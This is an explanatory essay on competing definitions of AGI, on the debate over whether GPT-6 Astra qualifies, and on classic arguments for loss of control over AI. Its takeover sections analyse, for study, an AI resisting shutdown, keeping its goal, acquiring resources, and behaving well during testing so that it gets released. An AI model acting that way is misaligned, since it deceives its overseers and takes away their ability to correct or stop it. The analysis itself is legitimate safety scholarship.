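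The scale placed the leading language models of 2023 in the general column at "Emerging AGI", the lowest level above no AI. According to Aguilera Briones, most earlier uses of "AGI" correspond to the next level, "Competent AGI", which no public system had reached when the scale came out. Competent means at least as good as the median skilled adult, but whether a system qualifies can depend on which tasks, adults and conditions the evaluator chooses.

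### A human profile of abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AGI to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built up over decades by analysing which test scores rise and fall together. The list has ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points, and an AI that scores 100 counts as AGI.

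Each broad ability covers several narrower ones with example tasks. To earn points for storing long-term memories, for instance, a system has to recall the gist of a story or keep following a user's correction without a reminder. There is no fixed set of questions, and anyone can check by hand whether a system can do the tasks. This makes it harder for developers to train for the test, but it also means two testers may disagree.

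| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Stockfish and AlphaFold would both score close to zero, since neither can read a question, recognise a picture or recall a fact. A pocket calculator might score slightly higher, because quick arithmetic counts towards speed.

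Hendrycks and colleagues weight the abilities equally to reward breadth. On the first four rows, GPT-5 would score 90 percent (36 out of 40 points). Those rows cover much of what people use a language model for, so someone who uses GPT-5 at work could reasonably find its overall score of 57 percent surprisingly low.

The zero for long-term memory is harder to interpret, because a language model can write notes to a file and read them later, which compensates for the lack of lasting memory in its network. Hendrycks and colleagues try to test the underlying abilities, so that a system can't score well just by compensating for a missing one. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman treats the form that memory takes as a detail and cares more about whether the system can learn from its users and adapt to them. A person with amnesia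 who keeps a good diary may manage well at work, but a psychologist testing their memory would still record a severe deficit. Whether notes should count depends on whether the score is supposed to predict what a system can do or measure how closely its mind resembles a person's.

### Learning new skills

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Goldfeder and colleagues prefer such definitions because speed of learning is easier to measure than performance at every task.

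A copy of Stockfish on someone's laptop doesn't learn new skills. Researchers can retrain AlphaFold for related problems, but they need many examples, and the program can't learn an unrelated skill such as bookkeeping. Adding skills one at a time wouldn't make either program meet ARC Prize's definition of AGI. A bundle of a thousand narrow programs might look general on a scale that counts tasks, but it wouldn't meet that definition if it couldn't learn the next task by itself.

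### Whether GPT-6 Astra qualifies

OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September 2026. Goldstuck reports in *AI is now superior to humans* that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended a press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". When reporters pressed him, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He said he personally thought Astra qualified and left readers to decide for themselves. OpenAI's launch page didn't describe Astra as AGI. Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, wrote on X that AGI had arrived.

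The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man defined AGI or gave a test for it. The society, a research organisation with its own conference and journal, compared Astra's published results with tests proposed since Turing's imitation game. These tests include Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, and Nils Nilsson's employment test, in which it has to do the jobs that people are paid to do.

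The comparison has many gaps. For the imitation game, the society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. It also declined to credit Astra with OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model had produced the proof, which was still open to independent scrutiny, and OpenAI had used Astra only to formalise and check it. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* reports the society's conclusion that the published evidence doesn't yet show that Astra is AGI. The missing results also don't show that Astra would fail.

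The table applies the four kinds of definition. The verdicts are my own reading of the evidence.

| Definition | Evidence about Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Paid work (OpenAI's charter) | 59.3% on a test of professional tasks, 41.4% on one of multi-step workflows | Probably not |
| Breadth and level (Levels of AGI) | Strong results in many fields, but no overall percentile | At least Emerging; Competent is arguable |
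| Human profile (Hendrycks and colleagues) | The original scores stop at GPT-5 | Open, and memory is the likeliest obstacle |
| Learning (ARC Prize) | Fewer actions than the typical human on 96% of game levels, in the adapted setup | Not shown |

The work scores in the first row are success rates, not comparisons with people, who might also fail many of the tasks. The charter's wording is a bigger obstacle to calling Astra AGI, because it covers all valuable work and Astra can't lay bricks or bathe a patient. Fortune (2025) paraphrases OpenAI's definition as covering only "cognitive tasks", which would make it much easier for a language model to satisfy.

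ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher quoted by the Australian Computer Society, thinks the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test for it.

The consultancy Forrester disagrees. Its *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses critics of moving the goalposts. The main example is the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who dismissed Huang's announcement as having "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus had helped write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, but he then judged Astra by ten tasks from a bet. Forrester thinks some of those tasks would take superintelligence. Marcus and Miles Brundage, who devised the tasks, regard success at eight of them as strong evidence of generality.

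Switching tests is fair to criticise, but it changed Marcus's verdict only if Astra would have passed the earlier test. That is open to doubt because, according to Diario TI, Forrester's own analysts acknowledge that the learning they saw in Astra lasted only for a session, so Astra would probably still lose points for long-term memory.

### The argument in *Nature*

Seven months before Astra's launch, four academics argued that existing language models were already generally intelligent. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, start from a common definition, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

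1. We judge that other people have general intelligence from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads.
2. It is only fair to judge machines in the same way.
3. Language models converse like people, reach gold-medal standard in olympiads and solve doctoral-level problems in several fields.
4. We credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than that.
5. So language models have general intelligence too.

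According to Erika Johnson's summary for the University of California, they also think a system can have general intelligence without being perfect, knowing every field or making revolutionary discoveries, because most people don't meet these standards either. It also doesn't have to work like a human brain, which they regard as only one possible design for a mind. It does need breadth, so a pocket calculator doesn't qualify, and Stockfish wouldn't either.

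Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in the same journal and published a longer version online. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they object that developers can train models for well-known tests, so high scores may not carry over to unfamiliar situations. They also deny that similar behaviour shows similar abilities. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs containing people, even ones they had never seen, but nobody concluded that pigeons could reason flexibly about people. In a more recent study, language models and humans rated the reliability of news sources. Their ratings often agreed, but when there was little evidence, the humans tended to withhold judgment while the models answered confidently.

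The first objection gained support the following month, when ARC-AGI-3 came out and the leading models scored close to zero on its unfamiliar games. Models with olympiad medals were failing at something many ordinary people can do. The objection is weaker against Astra, which solved nearly all of the games in the adapted setup.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin raised the second objection in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. A shopper can recognise fruit at a glance, but one who knows the shop also stocks convincing imitations should look more closely. Similarly, we know that engineers built language models to produce humanlike text, so we need more evidence of intelligence from them than from a person. I think this defeats the second step of the argument as it stands, but it doesn't show that the models lack intelligence, since closer inspection could still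 find it.

Chen and colleagues respond to the objection that language models learn too slowly by arguing that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good a player as one who took a single year. That is true of their skill at chess, but if both took up Go, most people would expect the faster learner to improve sooner. ARC Prize's definition is about this difference in how quickly they learn.

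Another commenter, Daniel Story, noticed an inconsistency in the article. It defines general intelligence by what humans can do, then rejects the requirement for a body as biased towards humans, although controlling a body is arguably a cognitive task that humans perform. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid this problem by stating at the outset that they exclude physical skills. *Turing cycles* (2026) adds that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". Someone who uses "AGI" in OpenAI's sense could accept that language models have general intelligence and still deny that they are AGI.

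Researchers never agreed on one original meaning of "AGI" that could settle the dispute over the term. Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that it originally required flexible competence in new situations and that their opponents have watered it down. They count economic definitions among the later, weaker ones. But Gubrud's use in 1997 already mentioned industrial and military work, and Agüera y Arcas thinks that language models met the original standard years ago.

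### Two questions, 69 years apart

Small changes in wording can also have a large effect on forecasts. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked some AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. It asked others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. According to Aguilera Briones, the researchers gave a 50% chance of machines being able to do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116.

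An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. Both questions were about what would be possible, so slow adoption by employers doesn't explain the gap. Perhaps "tasks" makes people picture something short and well defined, while "occupations" makes them think of surgeons and head teachers. The survey predates every model discussed in this section except GPT-4, so its dates are a poor guide to what researchers expect now. It is still a good reason to check what question was asked to produce any forecast of "AGI".

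### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019 in return for a licence to technology that OpenAI developed before AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) explains that Microsoft's commercial rights would end once OpenAI achieved AGI. The contract became public years later as evidence in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the contract defined AGI almost exactly as the charter does, except that it referred to "a highly autonomous system" in the singular. Under that wording, a collection of narrow programs would not qualify as AGI.

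The Information, a technology news site, reported in December 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Lawyers can argue about profits more easily than about intelligence, but this threshold has little to do with generality. If it was the whole test, a narrow system that designed extremely profitable drugs could have passed, and a general system that OpenAI gave away for free might have failed.

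OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Fortune reports that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration. A new agreement in October 2025 required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration. According to OpenAI (2025), Microsoft would keep its share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel confirmed AGI, and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would last until 2032 regardless.

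In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI said jointly that the contractual definition and the procedure were unchanged. Two months later they amended the agreement again, and OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison infers from those words that the clause is no longer in force. By the time Brockman spoke of the AGI era in September, the declaration apparently no longer affected what OpenAI owed Microsoft.

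### Who benefits from a verdict

While the clause was in force, OpenAI stood to gain from a definition of AGI that was easy to meet, and Microsoft from one that was hard to meet. Aguilera Briones argues that people should treat such definitions as they would a safety standard written by the company it regulates. The standard may be good, but its independence is in doubt, and the public should know who wrote it, who applies it and who can change it.

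Huang's announcement is an obvious case. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI that February and had sold it the chips that trained Astra. Huang was replying to the head of Crusoe, which built the data centre and had called its location the birthplace of AGI.

The Decoder reports that Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, a few months before OpenAI signed an agreement that depended on it. He and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later set a goal of building a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and said they would define what that meant when the time came. Setting a target and defining it afterwards gives a company even more freedom than picking a convenient definition in advance.

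Critics have interests too. Marcus has a bet and a long public record of scepticism to defend, and a foundation that runs tests for AGI would lose some of its purpose if everyone agreed that AGI had arrived. This doesn't show that anyone's verdict is wrong. Interests influence verdicts most when the definition leaves the most to judgement, as the charter's "most economically valuable work" does. They have less influence when the definition is fixed beforehand and people with nothing at stake apply it, which was the purpose of the expert panel.

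## Whether the argument for loss of control needs a definition of intelligence

The best-known argument that people could lose control of AI is about machines more intelligent than humans. If the argument depends on how "intelligent" is defined, anyone judging the danger first has to settle the disputes about the intelligence of Stockfish and GPT-6 Astra. Otherwise, they can judge the danger by asking what the machines can do.

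### The argument with the word in it

*Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes a 1951 warning from Alan Turing that even if people could keep thinking machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, they should feel greatly humbled.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1966) imagined a machine that far surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design an even better one. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He favoured building such a machine, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building it early. But he wrote that it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell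 them how to keep it under control.

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) turned Good's reasoning into a formal argument. It goes from human-level AI to AI more intelligent than any human, then to superintelligence, which he describes as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Each step assumes that nothing prevents it, such as a war or a decision to stop.

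Chalmers's argument doesn't cover what the machines would do. Bostrom (2012) addresses this in *The Superintelligent Will* with two theses about final goals, which are goals an agent pursues for their own sake. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, even one as odd as making as many paperclips as possible. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. For example, a machine with the paperclip goal can't make paperclips after someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that even if it places no value on its own existence.

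Together these claims give roughly the following argument. Every use of "intelligent" or a related word is in italics.

1. People will build a machine more *intelligent* than any human.
2. A more *intelligent* machine is better at designing *intelligent* machines, so each one can build a more *intelligent* successor, until one of them is a *superintelligence*.
3. Almost any level of *intelligence* can go with almost any final goal.
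4. Developers may fail to give the machine a goal that is safe for people.
5. For almost any final goal, a highly *intelligent* agent has reason to stay in operation, keep its goal and acquire resources.
6. A *superintelligence* could overcome human opposition.
7. So a *superintelligence* could take control from people, and might kill them by using up what they need to live.

The orthogonality thesis is only that harmful goals are possible, so it doesn't establish step 4, about developers failing, though the two are similar enough that step 4 is easy to overlook. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that people infer from the mere possibility of harmful goals that hostile AI is likely. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives one reason why developers might fail, which is that a machine that plans well and has a harmful goal would behave well during testing so that people would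 release it. That is a good reason not to rely on tests alone. But if people should expect good behaviour from safe and dangerous machines alike, seeing it tells them little about which kind they have.

### The argument without the word

Some safety researchers advise using the words "capabilities" or "competence" rather than "intelligence" in discussions of catastrophic risks, because many people connect intelligence with being conscious or human, which the argument doesn't require. People also connect it more with mathematics than with politics, although a machine that was good at politics might be more dangerous.

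Chalmers gives a version of the intelligence explosion argument that replaces intelligence with two capacities, G and H. G is an ability, such as programming, that helps a system build others with more of the same ability. H is an ability, such as designing weapons, that people care about for other reasons. Suppose human programming ability is 100 on some scale, and people can build a system that scores 110. If a system's ability to build successors grows at least in proportion to its programming ability, the new system can build one that scores 121, and so on. After 49 generations, the score is more than 100 times the human level. If a large enough increase in G always brings some increase in H, then H grows too.

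In his report on power-seeking AI, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith focuses on systems with three properties. The first is advanced capability, which means outperforming the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as research, engineering, strategy or persuasion. The second is the ability to make and carry out plans based on a model of the world. The third is strategic awareness, which means that this model represents what the system could do by gaining power over people and its surroundings.

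In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, another web page for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares divide the work of intelligence into prediction and steering. Prediction has a fairly objective standard. Suppose it rains on 80 percent of days, and a forecaster's score each day is the probability they gave to what happened. An honest forecast of 80 percent averages 0.68, but a forecast of 100 percent averages 0.8, so this rule rewards overconfidence. If the score is instead the logarithm of that probability, an honest forecast has the best average score, and a forecast of 100 percent gets an infinitely bad score on the first dry day.

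Good forecasters with the same information tend to agree, because there is only one world to predict. Steering means bringing about a chosen outcome, and skill at steering doesn't determine which outcome is chosen. For example, two equally skilled generals can fight on opposite sides.

The table uses these substitutes to restate the first six steps.

| Step | Without the word | What it needs now |
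|---|---|---|
| 1 | People will build machines that are better than anyone at AI research | Evidence about AI research in particular |
| 2 | These machines will build successors that are better still, and that also far exceed people at science, strategy and persuasion | Evidence that progress continues and that these abilities arrive together |
| 3 | Skill at prediction and planning can go with almost any final goal | The same support as before |
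| 4 | Developers may fail to give the machine a goal that is safe for people | The same support as before |
| 5 | For almost any long-term goal, a system that plans and understands its situation has reason to stay in operation, keep its goal and acquire resources | Evidence that systems will plan, understand their situation and have long-term goals |
| 6 | Machines that far exceed people at science, strategy and persuasion could overcome human opposition | Evidence about how much these abilities help against people's other advantages |

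The claim about goals in step 3 doesn't need the word "intelligence", because Bostrom already meant skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means and ends. In *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, Betz (2017) reconstructs the argument with "cognitive abilities" in that step.

The claim that superior machines would overcome people seems less obvious when we specify which abilities make them superior. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that more intelligent people don't generally rule the rest. By her rough figures, people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Money, allies and trust also bring power, and a new machine might have none of them.

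However, differences between people may be a poor guide to much larger differences. The online material for If Anyone Builds It notes that in thirty years humans won 77 Nobel Prizes in Chemistry and chimpanzees won none. No chimpanzee could close that gap by having better allies. The argument for loss of control is about machines whose lead over people is more like people's lead over chimpanzees, so Grace's figures are mainly evidence against expecting a slightly superior machine to take over.

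### Whether dangerous abilities arrive together

When safety researchers discussed the advice to talk about "capabilities" instead of "intelligence", some raised the drawback that people may then ask why anyone would build a machine that is good at deception. "Capabilities" suggests that developers can choose the useful abilities and leave out the rest, whereas "intelligence" suggests that the abilities have a common source, so a machine with some of them will probably have the others.

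One answer is that several companies are openly trying to build AI that is good at everything. Another is that the same ability can be both useful and dangerous. To explain fractions well, a tutor has to work out what the pupil believes and which sentence would change it, and a swindler has to do the same with a victim. A developer can train a system to refuse to swindle people, but can't easily remove the underlying ability without making the system a worse tutor.

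The reply is right that the argument depends on abilities occurring together, but calling them all "intelligence" isn't evidence that they do. People who think of intelligence as one thing would have wrongly expected a brilliant chess program to be good at other things. Evidence has to come from the type of system in question. Language models' scores on different tests have tended to rise together, which supports the claim for these models, but the pattern is loose. Models that did very well in mathematics contests were still far below grandmasters at chess.

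Chalmers makes the requirement easier to meet in two ways. Abilities only have to go together in some type of machine that people can build, not in every possible machine. They also don't have to be in the same machine. A system that was excellent at AI research but very bad at persuasion might be able to build another that was good at persuasion, though it might not choose to. Chalmers thinks a lack of motivation is the most likely reason an intelligence explosion wouldn't happen, since people or the machines might choose not to build successors.

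### Two senses of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the classic argument for loss of control uses "intelligence" in two different senses, so its conclusion does not follow from its premises.

Müller and Cannon's "Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality: Can We Have It Both Ways?" condenses the argument to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. "Superintelligent" here has the meaning Bostrom gives it in his book, something that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", so this premise is about general intelligence. The second premise is the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. In this thesis Bostrom means instrumental intelligence, the ability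 to find means to given ends.

Müller and Cannon then try using the same meaning of intelligence in both premises. If both are about general intelligence, the machine can reason about ethics, since ethics is a domain of interest. People sometimes reflect on their goals and change them, so a machine that surpasses people should be able to do the same, and the orthogonality thesis would need new support. If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, AlphaGo already has a great deal of it and is no threat, because it considers only Go. A dangerous successor would have to consider things outside the game, for instance that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that could realise this would never realise that some things are more important than winning at Go.

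Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that the argument needs only instrumental intelligence. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips can consider whether protecting ecosystems would be a better goal. But its only standard for "better" is the number of paperclips, and by that standard it should usually keep its goal.

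Häggström imagines one exception, in which a more powerful machine threatens to smash the paperclip maker and destroy every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip maker adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems. If the paperclip maker agrees, the more powerful machine will create and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The paperclip maker changes its goal, but only because that leads to more paperclips.

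As for ethics, Häggström thinks the machine could understand the claim that killing everyone is bad and still reject it. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" only means "bad for my goal", and killing everyone doesn't affect the machine's goal, then "killing everyone is bad" is false for that machine. He accepts that objective moral truths would complicate this. Bostrom had already argued that even if such truths exist, a machine could plan superbly while lacking whatever faculty people use to grasp them.

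Häggström shows that a machine could have broad abilities and a harmful goal without contradiction. He is less convincing about what real machines would do. When a biologist asked him why the paperclip maker couldn't see that another goal was worthier, he answered that if it switched for that reason, its goal had never been just to maximise paperclips. That is true by definition, but it doesn't show whether developers will build machines with such fixed goals.

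Reflection might not make a machine safe. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't advocate extinction. A machine that revised its goals after careful moral thought could find those arguments persuasive. They also accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage.

The restated argument names the same abilities in each step, so it does not switch between meanings of "intelligence." It still needs an answer to the objection's underlying question of whether a machine with broad abilities would come to adopt better goals by thinking about its goals, and no definition of intelligence can provide one.

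### Aims without a mind

Searle saw no real danger in superintelligent computers because he thought computers have no motivation or agency, only behaviour that people describe in those terms. Luciano Floridi, another philosopher, has also dismissed the threat, arguing that computers process symbols without understanding them. On this view, a machine without a mind has no aims of its own, so it can't turn against anyone.

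The chess engine Stockfish is a good test of this inference. Nearly everyone agrees that it isn't conscious, and Searle would say that it doesn't want to win. Yet whatever a human opponent tries, it finds moves that lead towards checkmate. People can disagree about whether it "really" has a goal, but the answer doesn't change how hard it is to beat. Yudkowsky and Soares use Stockfish as an example of steering without anything like a human mind.

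VanRullen (2025), in *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*, treats consciousness and intelligence as separate scales and argues that the danger depends mainly on intelligence, by which he means capability. He quotes a thought experiment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which an expert analyses a program and predicts that running it will destroy the human race. Learning that the program will also be conscious doesn't change the expert's prediction.

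Consciousness could still matter indirectly. VanRullen considers the possibilities that a conscious machine would feel empathy and so be safer, and that some advanced abilities require the same computations as consciousness. In *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, Yudkowsky and Soares guess that machines won't need consciousness, just as a robot arm doesn't need the blood that a human arm does.

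Searle could answer that Stockfish's aim came from its programmers, so any danger lies with people who give machines bad aims. That is a fair description of Stockfish, but a machine can act against its makers' wishes without inventing an aim. A smoke alarm that goes off whenever someone makes toast has no will of its own, yet it does something its owner doesn't want. The argument for loss of control needs only a machine that pursues something people didn't intend and is too capable for them to stop.

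Stockfish also shows that a program can win consistently without being better at everything. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes a position in which White has extra pieces that can't break through Black's defences, while Black can safely move the king back and forth. A beginner can see that the game will be a draw. Stockfish rates White as clearly winning until it searches far enough ahead to find the draw under the fifty-move rule, which allows a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. The post concludes that AI could defeat people in a fight for control of the future and still fail at things people find easy.

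That conclusion holds only if people can't exploit the failures. Positions like this one are rare in real games, and a human can seldom force one on Stockfish. The ring trick against KataGo was different, because even a human could use it at will. But researchers had found it by training a program against KataGo over many games. In a struggle for control, people might not get so many attempts.

### What Stockfish can't consider

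A person playing Stockfish can always turn off the computer. Stockfish will do nothing to prevent this, because it only chooses among legal chess moves, and none of them can keep the computer on. It has no representation of the computer it runs on. A million times more computing power would improve its chess without making it any harder to turn off.

Müller and Cannon discuss a different kind of chess computer, imagined by Steve Omohundro. It is told to maximise its chess performance and realises that more computing power, a secure electricity supply and its own survival would all help. It might go on to study its opponents' psychology, or conclude that killing all humans was the safest way to win. Müller and Cannon point out that this computer considers the world beyond the chessboard, which no actual chess program does. Omohundro's example is therefore about a general agent that happens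 to have chess as its goal, and making Stockfish stronger wouldn't turn it into such an agent.

Carlsmith's three properties help distinguish Stockfish from a general language model that runs a company's computer systems. Stockfish plans only within chess, its skill at chess brings hardly any power in the world, and it has no strategic awareness. The language model could come much closer to having all three properties, even if it played chess badly.

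Even broad ability and awareness may not be enough to cause loss of control. Grace points out that someone who cares only about winning their current timed chess game shouldn't spend that time gathering resources to play better later. An agent with such a short-term goal might still cheat, but it would have little reason to take over the world.

A system can also appear to pursue a goal without seizing every opportunity to advance it. Grace imagines a household robot built from a huge number of fixed responses, such as moving north when it is in the hallway. It might tidy a house reliably without looking for new ways to make houses tidy. Buyers might prefer such a robot to one that pursued tidiness by any available means. Whether future systems will be more like this robot or Omohundro's computer depends on how people train them and what customers want.

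### If all intelligence is specialised

Chollet argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is implausible because all intelligence is specialised. On his view, a mind works well only for certain kinds of problem and depends on a body, an environment and a culture, so improving the "brain" alone would soon stop helping. LeCun's view that even human intelligence is specialised suggests a similar objection, since Good's machine was supposed to surpass people at every intellectual activity.

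But in Chalmers's version, an intelligence explosion starts with a single ability that helps to produce more of itself. A system specialised in AI research would be enough, if what it built had the other abilities the argument requires. "Specialised" is also relative. People may be able to solve only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, and a machine with the same limit could still be better than them at science, strategy and persuasion. The paper that LeCun co-wrote even proposes that the field aim for AI that can learn to exceed humans at any important task they do.

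Chollet's point about culture is harder to answer. Grace makes a similar point by comparing Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Most of his power comes from knowledge and organisation that millions of people built. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, so a machine slightly better than one physicist couldn't make a new kind of weapon in an afternoon.

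This is a good reason not to compare one machine with one person, but a weaker reason to expect people to stay in control, because AI systems can read much of what humanity has written, and a company can run thousands of copies of a system at once. Grace guesses that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing information and working together. She also notes that people's power depends on what society allows them to do, such as hold a job, own property or give orders. People may refuse to give machines these permissions, or may find it profitable to give them more and more. How dangerous a system is therefore depends on what it has access to as well as what it can do.

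### Growth without a measure

Thorstad (2022) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that Chalmers and Bostrom rely on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth. One difficulty is that nobody can say how fast intelligence is growing without a way to measure it. After hearing Chalmers speak, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, writing for IEET, a think tank on the ethics of technology, complained that Chalmers refused to define AI, let alone its more intelligent successors. In his paper, Chalmers does describe each level of AI by comparison with humans, but for most of the argument he assumes that some measure of intelligence gives every system a number.

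Whether progress counts as an explosion can depend on how it is measured. Suppose each new version of a chess engine scores two points for every one its predecessor scores against it. Each version then gains about 120 points on the Elo scale, so progress looks steady. Measured by the odds of winning a point, however, strength doubles with each version, so progress looks explosive. After ten versions, the Elo rating has risen by about 1,200 points, and the odds of winning a point against the original engine are 1,024 to 1.

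Chalmers accepts that if the argument succeeds on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on a rescaled one. He therefore allows only measures that fit people's intuitive idea of what counts as far more intelligent, which makes the argument depend on rather vague intuitions. A better solution is to measure something that affects control directly, such as how long a machine takes to do research that takes a human team a year. If it takes a day, people will have trouble checking the work, whatever scale is used for intelligence.

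This solves the problem of definition but doesn't show that improvement would continue, because each improvement might make the next one harder. Suppose the first new generation is 10 percent better than its makers, and each later generation improves on the last by half as much, so by 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on. The total improvement would never reach 22 percent. If every generation were 10 percent better than the last, the total would grow without limit. Chalmers thinks diminishing returns may be the most serious obstacle of this sort, but he expects breakthroughs to outweigh them. He notes that Turing was only slightly more able than an average person, yet his designs led to the computer. One inventor is weak evidence for a claim about many generations of machines. Data on how much AI speeds up AI research would be far better evidence.

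People could also lose control without an explosion. Grace's outline of the case for concern includes a route in which AI systems gradually acquire more power and resources. People could keep making the systems more capable without any help from machines. If the explosion in step 2 didn't happen, people would have more time to notice what is happening and respond, though they still might not.

### What each definition of AGI makes people look for

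The argument for loss of control doesn't need the term "AGI" or "intelligence", but a definition of AGI can still influence which dangers people prepare for. For each kind of definition, the table lists one risk that it brings to mind and one that it makes easy to miss.

| Definition of AGI | Risk it draws attention to | Risk it makes easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Paid work (OpenAI's charter) | People lose their jobs, and with them their bargaining power | A system does few jobs but is very good at persuasion |
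| Profit (the reported OpenAI and Microsoft threshold) | One company gains too much wealth and influence | A dangerous system earns nothing because its developer never sells it |
| Breadth and level (Levels of AGI) | One system has every ability it needs to escape control | Several systems have those abilities between them |
| Human profile (Hendrycks and colleagues) | A system can replace or impersonate people in most mental tasks | A system is dangerous despite a very low score on one ability |
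| Learning (ARC Prize) | A system acquires dangerous skills after its developers have tested it | A system learns slowly but already has those skills from training |

GPT-5 scores zero for storing long-term memories, but a system with that score could still carry out a long plan by keeping notes. The human-profile definition could therefore mislead a safety team. If the team waited for the total score to reach 100, it would be tracking how human the system was, when the more urgent question was what the system could do with its notes.

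A company that promises extra precautions "when we reach AGI" could take them years earlier or later depending on the definition, and might never take them. It could instead tie each precaution to the ability that makes it necessary. For instance, before giving a system access to the internet, the company could test whether the system can copy itself to another computer.

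## Dangers from narrow systems, and where laws draw the line

The argument that we could lose control of AI is about machines with many abilities, but a machine with only one can also do great harm. On 6 May 2010, for example, automated trading programs that could do little except buy and sell helped push the Dow Jones share index down by nearly 1,000 points within minutes, before it recovered most of the loss.

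### A drug-design model that proposed poisons

In a 2022 demonstration, researchers used a drug-design model to propose toxic molecules. It produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, according to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design. Some were known chemical-warfare agents, and others were new molecules predicted to be more toxic. The researchers published the result as a warning and withheld the operational details.

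The demonstration shows how easily people can turn a tool for designing medicines to designing poisons. It doesn't show how poisonous the new molecules are, because nobody made or tested any of them. Making a substance also takes skills and materials that a list of molecules doesn't provide. But the model didn't need to converse, plan or understand what a weapon is, because the people using it supplied the aim.

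Policymakers have a similar worry about biological design tools, which learn from data such as protein or DNA sequences and propose new ones. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences that was a thousand times lower than the one for other models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Two months later, the US National Academies concluded that existing tools could help design simple things such as toxins but could not design a new virus from scratch. That September, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford announced that they had used AI to design complete, working genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They had excluded viruses that infect humans from the model's training data.

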